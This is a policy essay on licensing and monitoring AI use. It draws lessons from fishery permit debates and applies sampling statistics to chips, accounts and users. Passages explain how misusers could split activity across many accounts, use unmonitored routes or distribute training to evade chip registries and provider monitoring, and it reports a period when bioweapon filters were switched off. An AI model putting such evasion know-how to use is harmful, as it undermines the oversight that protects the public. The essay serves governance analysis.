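Even if nobody ever looked at the records, some people would stop asking sensitive questions. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign mail it considered communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The court reasoned that people might be afraid to ask, and gave schoolteachers without secure jobs as an example. A licence for all use of powerful AI would raise the same concern, since people would have to identify themselves to the authorities before asking anything.

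American courts allow some checks on users. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. A licence limited to tools for attacking computer networks would be easier to defend in court than one for general chatbots, because few people need such tools to read, learn or argue.

Many people would struggle to get a licence. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Others have the right documents but still fail identity checks. In Alenezi's forum post *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a certified bug bounty hunter (someone who earns rewards for reporting software flaws) describes a check that kept failing and restarting. Another user had trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an iPhone or iPad.

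A government could reduce exclusion by making the licence free, accepting several kinds of evidence and letting people apply in person. New York's requirement for an alternative to government documents is a useful precedent, although estimating an adult's age from a face is easier than establishing a name without papers. The restricted version for unlicensed users would also help if it remained good enough for ordinary work and study.

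A more fundamental objection is that the state would decide who may use AI to help them think. Until 1695, England required printers to get official approval for books, which let the government suppress ideas it disliked. Officials could do something similar by refusing AI licences to journalists or political opponents, and the harm would grow as more jobs came to depend on AI. The law could allow refusal only on a few grounds, such as a recent conviction for computer crime, and let applicants appeal to a court. These protections work well for driving licences in countries with independent courts, but they are weakest under the governments most likely to abuse their power.

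Finally, people who dislike the rules could switch to open-weight models or to services abroad. The AI driver's licence proposal acknowledges this danger and calls for international cooperation. The danger is greater with a personal licence than with a deployment licence, because each user has to take a course or show a document, whereas users of an approved service may never notice that it needed approval. The chat service Discord, for example, delayed a wider introduction of its age checks in 2026 after users objected, according to Help Net Security. Those who switched would include both criminals and honest people who valued their privacy, and neither group would have the safeguards of a hosted service.

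### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential can reduce the privacy problem because it proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each person no more than one credential, and that nobody, including the issuer, be able to connect that person's activities on different services.

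A person would first visit an issuer, such as a government office, and show that they were real and had not already enrolled. Their phone would create a secret number, and the issuer would certify it without seeing it. When the person later signed up for an AI service, the phone would prove that it held a certified secret without revealing whose it was. It would do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

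The phone would also calculate a pseudonym for that service. In simplified form:

Pseudonym = f(secret number, name of service)

The function f always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can recover the secret from the result. If the person with 50 accounts in the earlier example tried to open them all with one credential, the provider would see the same pseudonym 50 times and could reject 49 of the accounts. The same person would have an unrelated pseudonym at another provider, so the two companies could not combine their records.

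A licensing authority could issue a similar credential to people who had passed a course or a background check. Each person would get one credential, which providers could verify without learning the holder's name. The limit would hold only if there were a single issuer or if issuers could detect when someone had already applied to another. Otherwise, a person could get five credentials by enrolling with five issuers. People could also lend or sell their credentials, although a short expiry period would make that less worthwhile.

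Giving each user a separate pseudonym at each company would make bans hard to enforce, because someone banned by one company could start again at another. To prevent this, the scheme could calculate a single pseudonym for each user across all licensed services, so that every company could recognise a banned user. But the companies could then also compare their records of what each user had done, and a few personal details in one conversation might be enough to identify the person behind all of those records.

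The larger drawback is that attacks are harder to attribute. After an attack on a hospital, the provider could give the police a user's pseudonym and a record of that user's requests, but the issuer could not match the pseudonym to a name. The police would need other evidence, such as a payment or a network address. Even a name would not establish who was responsible if an AI agent had acted without a human order.

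A trustee could keep an encrypted copy of each licence holder's name and decrypt it only under a court order. The police could then trace a serious crime to a licence holder, but providers still would not know their users' names. Users would have to trust the trustee to keep the names safe and to resist any government that sought them without a court order.

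## Boat permits and angler permits in fisheries

An account can have many users, just as a fishing boat can carry many anglers. Between 2022 and 2025 the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council, which drafts the fishing rules for federal waters from North Carolina to Key West, debated whether to require permits for private boats or for individual anglers. Its proposal, Snapper Grouper Amendment 46, covered fishing for any of 55 species, including snappers, groupers, porgies and tilefish. Most of the Council's advisers favoured boat permits. The Council preferred angler permits, but stopped work on the proposal before adopting either.

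### The missing list of anglers

Managers set annual catch limits, so they need to know how many fish people take. Charter boats already hold federal permits and file electronic logbooks. Private anglers do neither, so the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal agency that approves and carries out the Council's rules, has to estimate their catch. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Amendment 46 to the Fishery Management Plan for the Snapper Grouper Fishery* (2025), a draft of the proposal, describes the two surveys it uses. Interviewers at docks and boat ramps record what anglers have caught, and a postal questionnaire asks households how many trips they made. In simplified form:

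Estimated catch = number of trips × average catch per trip

NMFS sends its questionnaire to addresses from state fishing licences and from a postal list that includes nearly every American household. Few people at those addresses fish for grouper miles offshore. In the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Snapper Grouper Committee Transcript* (2023), Andy Strelcheck of NMFS explains that a permit could narrow the search from millions of licence holders to hundreds of thousands of offshore anglers. NMFS could then sample from the permit list and send more of its questionnaires to people who fish offshore.

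The estimates are weakest for fish that anglers rarely catch and for short seasons. NMFS sends out the questionnaire every two months, but the 2025 recreational red snapper season lasted two days, according to the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Summary Report Snapper Grouper Committee* (2025).

But a better list cannot correct a badly designed questionnaire. In a pilot study published in 2023, NMFS changed the order of the questions and got estimates of fishing trips that were generally 30–40% lower. If the old questionnaire gave an estimate of 200,000 trips, and interviewers found an average of one red snapper for every four trips, the estimated catch would be 50,000 fish. With the reordered questions, it would fall to between 30,000 and 35,000. Tim Griner, a Council member who leaned towards boat permits, doubted that any permit would help while the survey had such problems.

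The permit would have had no entry requirements, although the Council was considering a short course on topics such as releasing fish alive. It would probably have cost $25. This was closer to compulsory registration than to licensing, as defined earlier, so the case is better evidence about listing and checking people than about refusing them.

### The advisers' case for boats

A technical panel of survey and fisheries specialists met five times between August 2022 and April 2024. It recommended a boat permit at its first meeting and kept that recommendation throughout. Its reasons, given in the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Summary Report Snapper Grouper Recreational Permitting and Reporting Technical Advisory Panel* (2022), were mostly practical. There are fewer boats than anglers, and an interviewer can write down a boat's number without asking anyone for papers.

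The choice between boat and angler permits made little difference to the statistics, at least initially. NMFS already samples households, so it could use either kind of permit as long as the records included an address. In its *Summary Report* of November 2022, the panel described the likely gain in precision as modest. In its *Summary Report* of August 2023, it concluded that the two permits would improve precision by a similar amount and that any further gain would depend on changes to the surveys. By its *Summary Report* of April 2024, the panel thought that a boat permit would probably do more to support later improvements.

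The boat permit had its clearest advantage in fieldwork. Interviewers already record each boat's number, but the standard dockside survey does not ask about licences. The panel thought the question could be sensitive, because anglers might think the interviewer was checking whether they had broken the law.

States also often exempt children, older people or members of the armed forces from buying an angler's licence, and some issue lifetime licences. Exempt anglers still catch fish, so statisticians have to estimate how many are missing from the list of licence holders. A boat permit would probably avoid most of this problem, since the boat would need one whoever was aboard.

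The panel acknowledged that a boat permit would not fully show who was aboard. It would also suit an education requirement less well, because the owner might take the course while the other anglers learned nothing. Members disagreed somewhat about how much this mattered. Florida Politics' *Uncertainty stalks proposal for federal snapper grouper fishing permit* reported that one member, Salmon, objected that a boat permit might not capture everyone fishing from the boat, while another, Foster, thought boat permits were at least as easy to work with.

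Enforcement officers told the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council that boat permits were generally easier to enforce, because they could check a boat's number from a distance instead of asking each angler for a permit (*Summary Report Law Enforcement Advisory Panel*, 2024). The exceptions were rented boats and boats whose owners had stayed ashore. In those cases the permit holder might be a company, and officers were unsure whom to penalize. The technical panel expected rentals to be a small problem because most stay near the coast, but it noted that the owner of any boat might be absent.

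A separate panel of private anglers also preferred the boat permit, partly because an angler permit might put some people off fishing. The Council's general advisory panel for the fishery wanted a permit of either kind, together with education and compulsory catch reports.

Staff working on the amendment were mainly concerned about cost. In a June 2025 paper for the South Atlantic Fishery Management Council, they warned that permitting anglers could cost ten times as much as permitting boats. The existing permit system handles boats, and NMFS would probably have to build a new one for anglers. It would also have to process far more applications. NMFS spends more than $60 to process a typical $25 permit. If the fishery had 20,000 boats and 200,000 anglers, processing would cost over $1.2 million a year for boats and over $12 million for anglers. NMFS could not use the fees to cover this, because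 they go to the US Treasury.

### Why the Council preferred anglers

The Council's snapper grouper committee chose the angler permit in December 2023, although most members said at the start of the meeting that they weren't ready to choose. According to the transcript, they worried mainly about finding the right person. Trish Murphey pointed out that people rent boats, and also sell them without updating the permit, so a survey might contact someone who no longer owned the boat. Tom Roller, who proposed the angler permit, knew many people who shared a boat, including families with five or six members using the same one.

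Carolyn Belcher compared the boat permit to a red-light camera, which photographs a number plate but cannot show who was driving. Belcher said many towns had spent heavily on these cameras and later taken them down.

Griner replied that annual renewal, hull numbers and state registrations would solve these problems, and that tourists would be much harder to track than boats. Someone might buy an angler permit for a three-day visit and go home to Ohio without knowing what they had caught.

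Consistency with the states also mattered. Florida and the Gulf states that ran their own schemes already had angler permits, and the Council wanted to exempt people who held an equivalent state permit. An angler permit might also be easier to extend to people who fish from the shore or under bridges, if the states cooperated. Judy Helmey said that in Georgia one licence covers all the passengers on a charter boat, but they have to buy their own if they later fish from a pier.

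Near the end of the debate, Mel Bell asked whether NMFS could afford to issue so many permits. Strelcheck suggested setting cost aside for the moment, but admitted there was no clear way to pay for the scheme. The South Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *Summary Report Snapper Grouper Committee* (2023) records that nobody opposed the motion and the full Council approved it.

The Council and its technical panel were partly answering different questions. A year earlier the Council had dropped the idea of making anglers report their catch, so the permit's main remaining purpose was to improve estimates of fishing trips. The panel had the stronger case for that purpose, since a boat permit would improve the estimates about as much as an angler permit at a much lower cost. The Council's reasons are stronger if the permit is meant to educate anglers or to hold a particular person responsible.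 The enforcement officers had said the choice should depend on what the Council wanted the permit to do.

The Council paused the amendment in June 2025, before the public hearings planned for that summer, and put off the final decision so that it could concentrate on removing regulations in line with recent executive orders. *Federal Fishery Managers Consider New Approaches* (South Atlantic Fishery Management Council, 2025) gives this reason and also mentions cuts to the agency's staff and budget. The pause is therefore no evidence against the angler permit. By September the Council was considering whether to manage recreational red snapper jointly with the states (South Atlantic Fishery Management Council, *SAFMC Update and Liaison Report September 2025*, 2025).

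### The Mid-Atlantic tilefish permit

Since August 2020, private boats have needed a federal permit to fish for golden or blueline tilefish north of the North Carolina-Virginia border. The rules also required an electronic report within 24 hours of returning to port from any trip on which people targeted or kept tilefish.

Spud Woodward, a member of the South Atlantic Council, said in December 2023 that compliance was low and the programme was not achieving its purpose, according to the committee transcript. But a shortage of reports is hard to interpret, because permit holders who never fished for tilefish had nothing to report.

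The South Atlantic's technical panel had warned that people take out permits they don't use, and cited a North Carolina gillnet permit that some fishermen held "just in case". A list of permits doesn't show whether a boat is idle or its owner is ignoring the rules.

The failure probably has more to do with self-reporting than with issuing permits to boats. The federal permit for recreational fishing for tuna, swordfish, billfish and sharks is also issued to the boat, and it covers everyone aboard. Survey staff use the list of permits to decide whom to contact, so their estimates don't depend entirely on owners remembering to report. About 30% of the permits turn over each year, so the list needs regular updating.

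Charter boat reporting can work better when permit renewal depends on it. In both the South Atlantic and the Gulf, the permit belongs to the boat, but far fewer operators complied with the reporting rules in the South Atlantic. The Gulf Council's *Ad Hoc Charter For-Hire AP meeting summary* (2024) reports the reasons an NMFS official thought likely. The Gulf had a limited number of permits, and operators had to report to renew theirs. They also reported every day, which is easier than reconstructing a week's catch from memory. The technical panel warned that without proper enforcement, compulsory reporting gradually becomes voluntary in practice.

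### Florida's reef fish designation

Florida issues its permit to the angler. Since July 2020, people who fish from a private boat on the state's Atlantic coast for any of 13 species, such as red snapper and gag grouper, have had to register as State Reef Fish Anglers. The designation is free and lasts a year. Many people who are exempt from the ordinary saltwater licence still need it, but children under 16 do not. Jessica McCawley, who chaired the Council's committee, said Florida had worked on the designation for about five years before the legislature approved it.

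Florida surveys the anglers on the list rather than relying on them to report every catch, and it sends interviewers to places where reef anglers are likely to come ashore. The interviewers ask each angler whether they have the designation, which helps statisticians correct for people missing from the list. The state also uses boat registrations to organise the survey, so even this angler-based scheme depends partly on registering boats.

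Managers have enough confidence in the results to want to use them, though that does not show how accurate the data are. In December 2023 the Council delayed changes to the catch limits for yellowtail snapper until scientists had updated the stock assessment with Florida's estimates. Strelcheck said that better estimates of fishing effort had been the biggest improvement from state surveys in the Gulf.

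Florida's experience also does not show that anglers are a better unit than boats, because the state has not tried a boat permit for the same fish. The technical panel thought that a boat permit might improve the state's survey and reduce the burden on anglers. The contrast with tilefish is also misleading, because Florida's staff go out and ask people what they caught, while the Mid-Atlantic programme waited for reports to arrive. Florida also has far more fishing to observe, since it accounts for 85.1% of private anglers' landings of snapper, grouper and related fish in the South Atlantic region.

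### Boats as accounts, anglers as users

A private boat is similar to a company's account with an AI provider. The boat's owner corresponds to the company, and the anglers to its employees. Both the boat and the account have a number that identifies them without anyone having to question their users. A charter boat is more like a deployment, because the operator holds the permit and serves the public. Amendment 46 would not have required passengers to have their own permits, although the captain's responsibility for them raises separate questions about attribution.

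Much of the advice to the Council also applies to AI. When a customer resells access to a model, the name on the provider's records is not that of the person responsible, which is the same problem an officer has when stopping a rented boat. A licence for individual users would attract exemptions, perhaps for pupils using a school service or people without identity documents, leaving the regulator with an incomplete list. Training is also easier to tie to a person than to an account. An account licence would be a poor way to deliver the course in the AI driver's licence proposal, because one employee could take it on behalf of 100 people.

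The difference in cost could be larger for AI than for fishing. The hypothetical provider described earlier has 10,050 accounts and 1,000,001 users. If every licence cost the same to process, licensing the users would cost about 100 times as much as licensing the accounts.

A government should therefore decide what it wants from a licence before it chooses the unit. If it mainly wants to know how much misuse occurs, starting with accounts is cheaper, because providers already have a list of them. If it wants to ban a particular person, it has to identify users. It could also combine the two, as Florida does with anglers and boats. For example, it could license accounts and require each company to label every request with a code for the individual user.

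The tilefish programme suggests that a regulator should not depend on licence holders to report their own activity. Someone who used a model to plan a break-in would have even less reason to report it than an angler has to report a tilefish. Hosted AI has an advantage over fishing because the provider can record requests as they arrive, unless it has agreed not to keep them.

### Where the comparison fails

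Accounts are easier to multiply than boats, which are large and expensive. An owner who wanted permits for 50 boats would normally have to obtain 50 boats, but one person can open 50 accounts with little more than 50 email addresses. The campaigns to copy Anthropic's models allegedly used about 24,000 accounts. The main argument for the boat permit is that the fishery has fewer boats than anglers, so listing boats saves work. This argument is weaker for accounts, because thousands of them can lead to the same customer. An account can also be active when nobody is present, since an agent can work through the night, while a boat needs someone aboard to catch fish.

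Some people fish from the shore without a boat, and the Council has no authority to require a federal permit from them. Similarly, people who run open-weight models at home have no account to license. But shore anglers cannot reach the deepwater species, while someone with a good open model and enough chips may be able to do much of what a hosted model allows.

Catches are also common and fairly easy to count. An interviewer can usually look at the fish, identify them and measure them. Anglers sometimes dispute the identification, claiming that an undersized American red snapper is a Caribbean red snapper, which looks very similar and has no size limit. Such uncertainty is much more common with AI. A provider may have no way to tell whether a request to find a flaw in a program comes from an attacker or from the company that wrote the program.

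Serious misuse of AI, such as an attack on a hospital, is also rare, and rare events were hard to estimate even in the fishery. The technical panel thought a permit alone would at best modestly improve the estimates for deepwater species. For the rarest fish, every angler might have to report, and even that might fail if people caught them only by accident.

Most anglers have little reason to hide their fishing from interviewers. Some refuse an interview because they are busy, and statisticians can estimate their answers from those of similar anglers. This method works less well when people refuse because of what they have done. People who misuse AI would be especially likely to avoid a survey, give false answers or use someone else's account, so the answers of honest users would be a poor guide to how the rest use AI.

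Overfishing is the combined effect of many small catches. If a survey misses one boat in 20, its estimate of the total catch will be somewhat low, and managers can allow for this by setting a more cautious limit. AI misuse can also cause harm through many small acts, such as fraudulent messages, and the methods of fisheries management suit that problem fairly well. They are much less suited to a catastrophe that one person could cause, because even a regulator that misses only one user may miss that person.

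## Sampling chips, accounts and people

The South Atlantic Council wanted a fishing permit mainly because it would produce a list of people or boats to survey. An AI regulator would also need a list to sample from, called a sampling frame, because nobody can examine everything that a billion users do. Its estimates from a random sample would describe only the chips, accounts or people on that list.

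A licensing scheme automatically produces a list of licence holders, but that list may be a poor sampling frame. The United States has a national registry of saltwater anglers, made up of state lists of licence holders. NOAA, the parent agency of NMFS, surveys anglers by post. Its technical account of the survey, *Marine Recreational Information Program Fishing Effort Survey*, explains that exemptions and illegal fishing leave too many gaps for the registry to work as a frame on its own. NOAA therefore uses the registry only to divide the addresses on its postal list into households with a licensed angler and households with no match, so that it can sample the two groups at different rates. It writes to about 350,000 addresses a year and expects about 110,000 replies.

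An AI regulator could similarly draw its sample from a provider's full list of accounts, match them against the licence register, and check the unmatched accounts more often. It could also prevent some of the gaps. The National Academies' *Review of the Marine Recreational Information Program* (2017) summarises a 2006 study that recommended registering every saltwater angler. States could still let older people fish for free, provided they registered. A government could likewise excuse pupils from the fee or the exam for an AI licence but still register them.

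### Four defects in a list

A list can be defective in four main ways. It may omit units or include entries that don't belong, such as a service that has closed. It may also list the same unit more than once or group several units under one entry. All four defects can occur whether licences attach to compute, deployments, accounts or individual users.

| What the list covers | Missing | Doesn't belong | Duplicate | Cluster |
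|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before registration began | Scrapped chips | A chip listed under its old and new owners | A data centre with a single entry |
| Deployments | Models that a company uses only internally | Closed services | One service registered under two brand names | One entry for a model behind hundreds of applications |
| Accounts | Accounts outside the provider's monitoring | Dormant accounts | One customer's 50 accounts | A company account with 100 users |
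| People | Unlicensed or exempt users | Licence holders who never use AI | A person with licences from two issuers | A licence that a family shares |

Units missing from the list usually cause the most serious problems, because a larger sample from the same list will never reach them. Entries that don't belong on the list mostly waste effort. If a tenth of the accounts on a list are dormant, 1,000 random checks will include about 900 active accounts. Unless the provider excludes dormant accounts from the calculation, they also make misuse look rarer than it is among active customers.

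In a serious case of missing units, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models for eleven months between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so reviewers who worked from the filters' logs could not have found these conversations. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had overlooked the platforms. When the company disclosed the gap in August, it said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed.

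Statisticians sometimes fill a gap in their data with an assumption. Interviewers for the fishing surveys cannot reach private marinas, so the estimates assume that trips from private marinas yield the same average catch as trips from public ones, according to the National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021). A provider that can't read some customers' requests could similarly assume that they misuse its model as often as everyone else. That might overstate misuse among trusted organisations that have negotiated an exemption from monitoring, and badly understate it among people who looked for an unmonitored route to hide what they were doing.

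### How many checks it takes to find one case

Suppose the regulator has a sound list. Let p be the prevalence of misuse, s the sensitivity of a check (the chance that it recognises misuse when misuse is present), and n the number of units the regulator draws at random. Each check finds a case with probability ps and fails to find one with probability 1 − ps. All n checks fail with probability (1 − ps)^n, so:

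Chance of finding at least one case = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

If one user in 10,000 misuses a model and a check always detects misuse, the regulator must check about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. As a rule of thumb, the number of users to check is 3 divided by ps, where p is the share of users who misuse the model and s is the probability that a check detects misuse. If a check detects only half of all misuse, the regulator must check about 60,000 users.

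If the regulator checks 30,000 people with a perfect test and finds no misuse, it can be fairly confident that fewer than one user in 10,000 misuses the model, but it can't conclude that nobody does.

A sample meant to find one case would also miss most misusers. At this prevalence, the hypothetical provider with a million users would have about 100 misusers, and a sample of 30,000 would miss about 97 of them. Estimating prevalence reliably takes more checks. NOAA chooses its samples so that the standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to throw off an estimate, is at most 20% of the estimate. To meet that standard, the regulator would have to find about 25 cases, which means checking about 250,000 people. If the regulator is worried about a single user who might cause a catastrophe, it must check 95% of all users to have a 95% chance of including that person.

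Sampling accounts takes about as much review as sampling individual users. If each account has 100 users and misusers are scattered at random, about 1% of accounts contain one, so a sample of 300 accounts has the same 95% chance of including a misuser. But a person or program still has to read the activity of all 30,000 users on those accounts.

Sampling accounts saves work only if the provider can detect signs of misuse from the account as a whole. It might notice a sudden jump in traffic, a payment card used on banned accounts, or requests that don't fit the customer's stated business. Checking for these signs would miss more misuse than reading everything. If it caught one affected account in ten, the provider would need to check about 3,000 accounts, though each check might take a few seconds. This method would work best when most of an account's activity is misuse, and worst when one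 employee in a hundred sends an occasional bad request.

### Inspecting chips at random

Large training runs are much easier to find by sampling because each one uses so many chips. Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a directory of chip owners, read the records and require each owner to show what training produced them.

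If a forbidden training run uses 1% of the chips on the list, and all of those chips hold a usable record, sampling 299 chips gives a 95% chance of detecting the run. If only half of them hold a usable record, the required sample doubles to about 600. The probability that a chip used in the run holds a usable record is the sensitivity term in the formula.

Random inspection becomes more expensive as chips multiply and training becomes more efficient, because a run then uses a smaller share of all listed chips and takes more checks to find. The 30,000-chip training run in the earlier example would use 1% of a stock of 3 million chips. If the stock grew to 30 million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to find the same run. If better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with 200 chips, inspectors would need about 45,000 checks even if the stock stayed at 3 million.

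Inspectors must also spread their checks across the whole list, because a training run is usually concentrated in one or a few data centres. If they check 299 chips in one building, they learn nothing about the other buildings. A random sample might send them to dozens of sites, but the work still looks manageable for very large runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register to catch diverted chips. It argues that auditors wouldn't have to check every chip or seller, because a frontier training run would need a great many chips.

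The weak point in sampling chips is the list they are sampled from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a chip registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips as of 2023. A registry of new chips would omit those already sold, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. But a list based on sales records can show the wrong owners. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

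Inspectors can test whether a list is complete. At a data centre, they could compare each chip's unique identifier with the register, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. They could then compare the building's power use with what the listed chips should draw, and a large excess would suggest undeclared chips. To find data centres missing from the list, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests infrared satellite images, the records of companies that supply specialised equipment, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms.

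A developer might respond by spreading a training run over many small, unlisted sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a good registry makes this difficult. Distributed training is less efficient, so it takes more chips, and a developer would have to smuggle or manufacture them on a large scale. If chips also had to report their location, the authorities would notice if thousands stopped at once.

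This is persuasive if the registry covers nearly all chips and somebody investigates the gaps. The United States has done this poorly so far. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Checking 299 listed chips would take far fewer resources than identifying the chips missing from the list.

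Some proposals would replace sampling at known sites with constant monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have inspectors continuously verify how declared clusters use their chips. It might also limit the speed of connections between chips, which would make large training runs impractical but still let the chips run finished models. Neither method would reveal what individual users ask those models to do, since a harmful conversation may occupy a chip for less than a minute.

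### One person with 50 accounts

Duplicate accounts affect account sampling in two opposite ways. Suppose a provider reads the activity on a random 1% of its accounts. The chance that it reads at least one of a misuser's accounts is 1% if the misuser has one account and 39.5% (1 − 0.99^50) if the misuser has 50.

But someone who divides the work evenly among 50 accounts shows only 2% of it on each. A reviewer might see a request to tidy up a few lines of code and be unable to tell that they belong to a program for hacking into hospitals. The provider has only about a 9% chance of reading two or more of the accounts, and a reviewer would still have to notice that they were connected. So the provider is much more likely to come across this person than to come across an ordinary misuser, but may be less likely to recognise the misuse.

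Duplicate accounts also distort estimates of prevalence. Suppose this person is the hypothetical provider's only misuser. Prevalence is then 50 in 10,050 accounts, or about one in 200, but only one in a million people. A regulator that saw only the account figure might impose expensive checks on thousands of honest companies because of one individual.

The best remedy is to link each customer's accounts before sampling, using the kinds of clues that exposed the campaigns to copy Claude. The provider can then draw customers at random and read everything on all their accounts. Linking won't always succeed, but even partial links let the provider see more of a customer's activity together.

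### Misusers who work together

The calculation for company accounts assumed that misusers were scattered at random, but real misusers may work together. A fraudulent company may employ a team to write deceptive letters, while most companies employ nobody who does. If the provider reads all of such a team's activity, it learns less from the second member than from the first, because it could already have guessed that the first member's colleagues were doing the same.

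Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people sampled from each account, and r measures how alike people on the same account are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all behave identically. With 100 people per account and an r of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. A sample of 30,000 people from 300 complete accounts therefore estimates prevalence about as precisely as 5,000 people drawn individually.

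Even an r of 0.05 means that misusers come in groups of about six when only one user in 10,000 is a misuser. The provider's 100 misusers would then be on about 17 accounts, instead of nearly 100 if they were scattered. Reading 300 complete accounts would give about a 40% chance of finding at least one misuser. A 95% chance would require reading about 1,800 accounts, which cover 180,000 people.

The provider could get a more precise estimate by sampling more accounts and fewer people from each. Ten people from each of 3,000 accounts would still make a sample of 30,000, but the design effect would fall to 1.45. This works only if the provider can tell the people on an account apart, which gives a regulator another reason to require companies to label each request with a code for the user.

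The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when one person has several conversations. In 2026 Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each. Even if each person's sessions were very alike, with an r of 0.5, the design effect would be only about 1.35. It would be higher if a few people accounted for many of the sessions.

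### False alarms

Like the background checks discussed earlier, automatic checks flag some honest people as well as misusers. Suppose a provider scans its one million users, of whom 100 are misusers, with a system that catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The system will flag 90 misusers and about 1,000 honest users, so only about 8% of the people it flags are misusers.

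The system wrongly flags only one honest user in a thousand, but there are so many honest users that they make up most of the people flagged. If the provider automatically suspended everyone it flagged, it would cut off eleven honest users for each misuser, and more if it suspended whole company accounts.

A second check of the flagged users helps. If it catches 90% of the misusers among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the honest users, the provider is left with 81 misusers and about ten honest people. Together, the two checks miss 19 misusers, compared with ten for the first check alone. The improvement will be smaller if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, as two AI systems with similar training might.

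False alarms can also ruin an estimate of prevalence. The first scan flagged about 1,090 people, so counting flags would make misuse appear eleven times as common as it is. A statistician who knew the exact false-alarm rate could subtract the expected 1,000 errors. But if the true rate was 0.11% and they believed it was 0.10%, the scan would produce another 100 false alarms, as many as there are misusers. When misuse is rare, the regulator needs to know the error rate very precisely, and can learn it only by having people review a random sample of cases, including some the system did not flag.

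Anthropic faced this problem when it reviewed the contractors' conversations. It had an AI model read every message people had sent during the eleven months, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although The Next Web notes that a few conversations were potentially useful for both harmless and harmful purposes.

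The review shows that a little context can quickly shrink a list of suspects. It is weaker evidence that nothing bad happened, because staff apparently did not read a random sample of the transcripts the model had labelled safe, so they had no direct measure of how much misuse it had missed in this set.

### What providers' monitoring shows

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes figures on its monitoring, showing how many accounts it has banned, how many of those bans users appealed, and how many it reversed.

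| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, and a few operators with huge networks of fake accounts could explain much of the rise. The total also includes people banned for using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Without knowing how many accounts Anthropic checked, or how many people were behind them, nobody can calculate from these bans how common misuse is.

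The appeals don't give a false-alarm rate either. Anthropic reversed only 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026, but most banned users never appealed, and some of them were probably honest people who gave up or moved to another chatbot. The success rate of appeals rose from 3% to 11%, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or that it became more willing to admit them.

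Anthropic also uses a tool called Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An AI model first summarises each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another check removes any description that still contains private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, but not the conversations.

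In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category. One run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a provider could process one conversation from each of 30,000 users for about $15. Computing costs are no longer much of an obstacle to large samples. Privacy and the staff time needed to investigate the results are now bigger constraints.

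For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This version has found misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable, but the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio can therefore link some of the activity that a person has split across 50 accounts. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groupings.

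Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes by Anthropic's ordinary filters. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, questions about computer security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also missed a good deal, flagging 60% of a group of conversations about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play with sensitive themes. If all those conversations broke the rules, these percentages are the filters' sensitivity, and a provider that assumed 90% sensitivity for every kind of misuse would seriously underestimate how common some kinds are.

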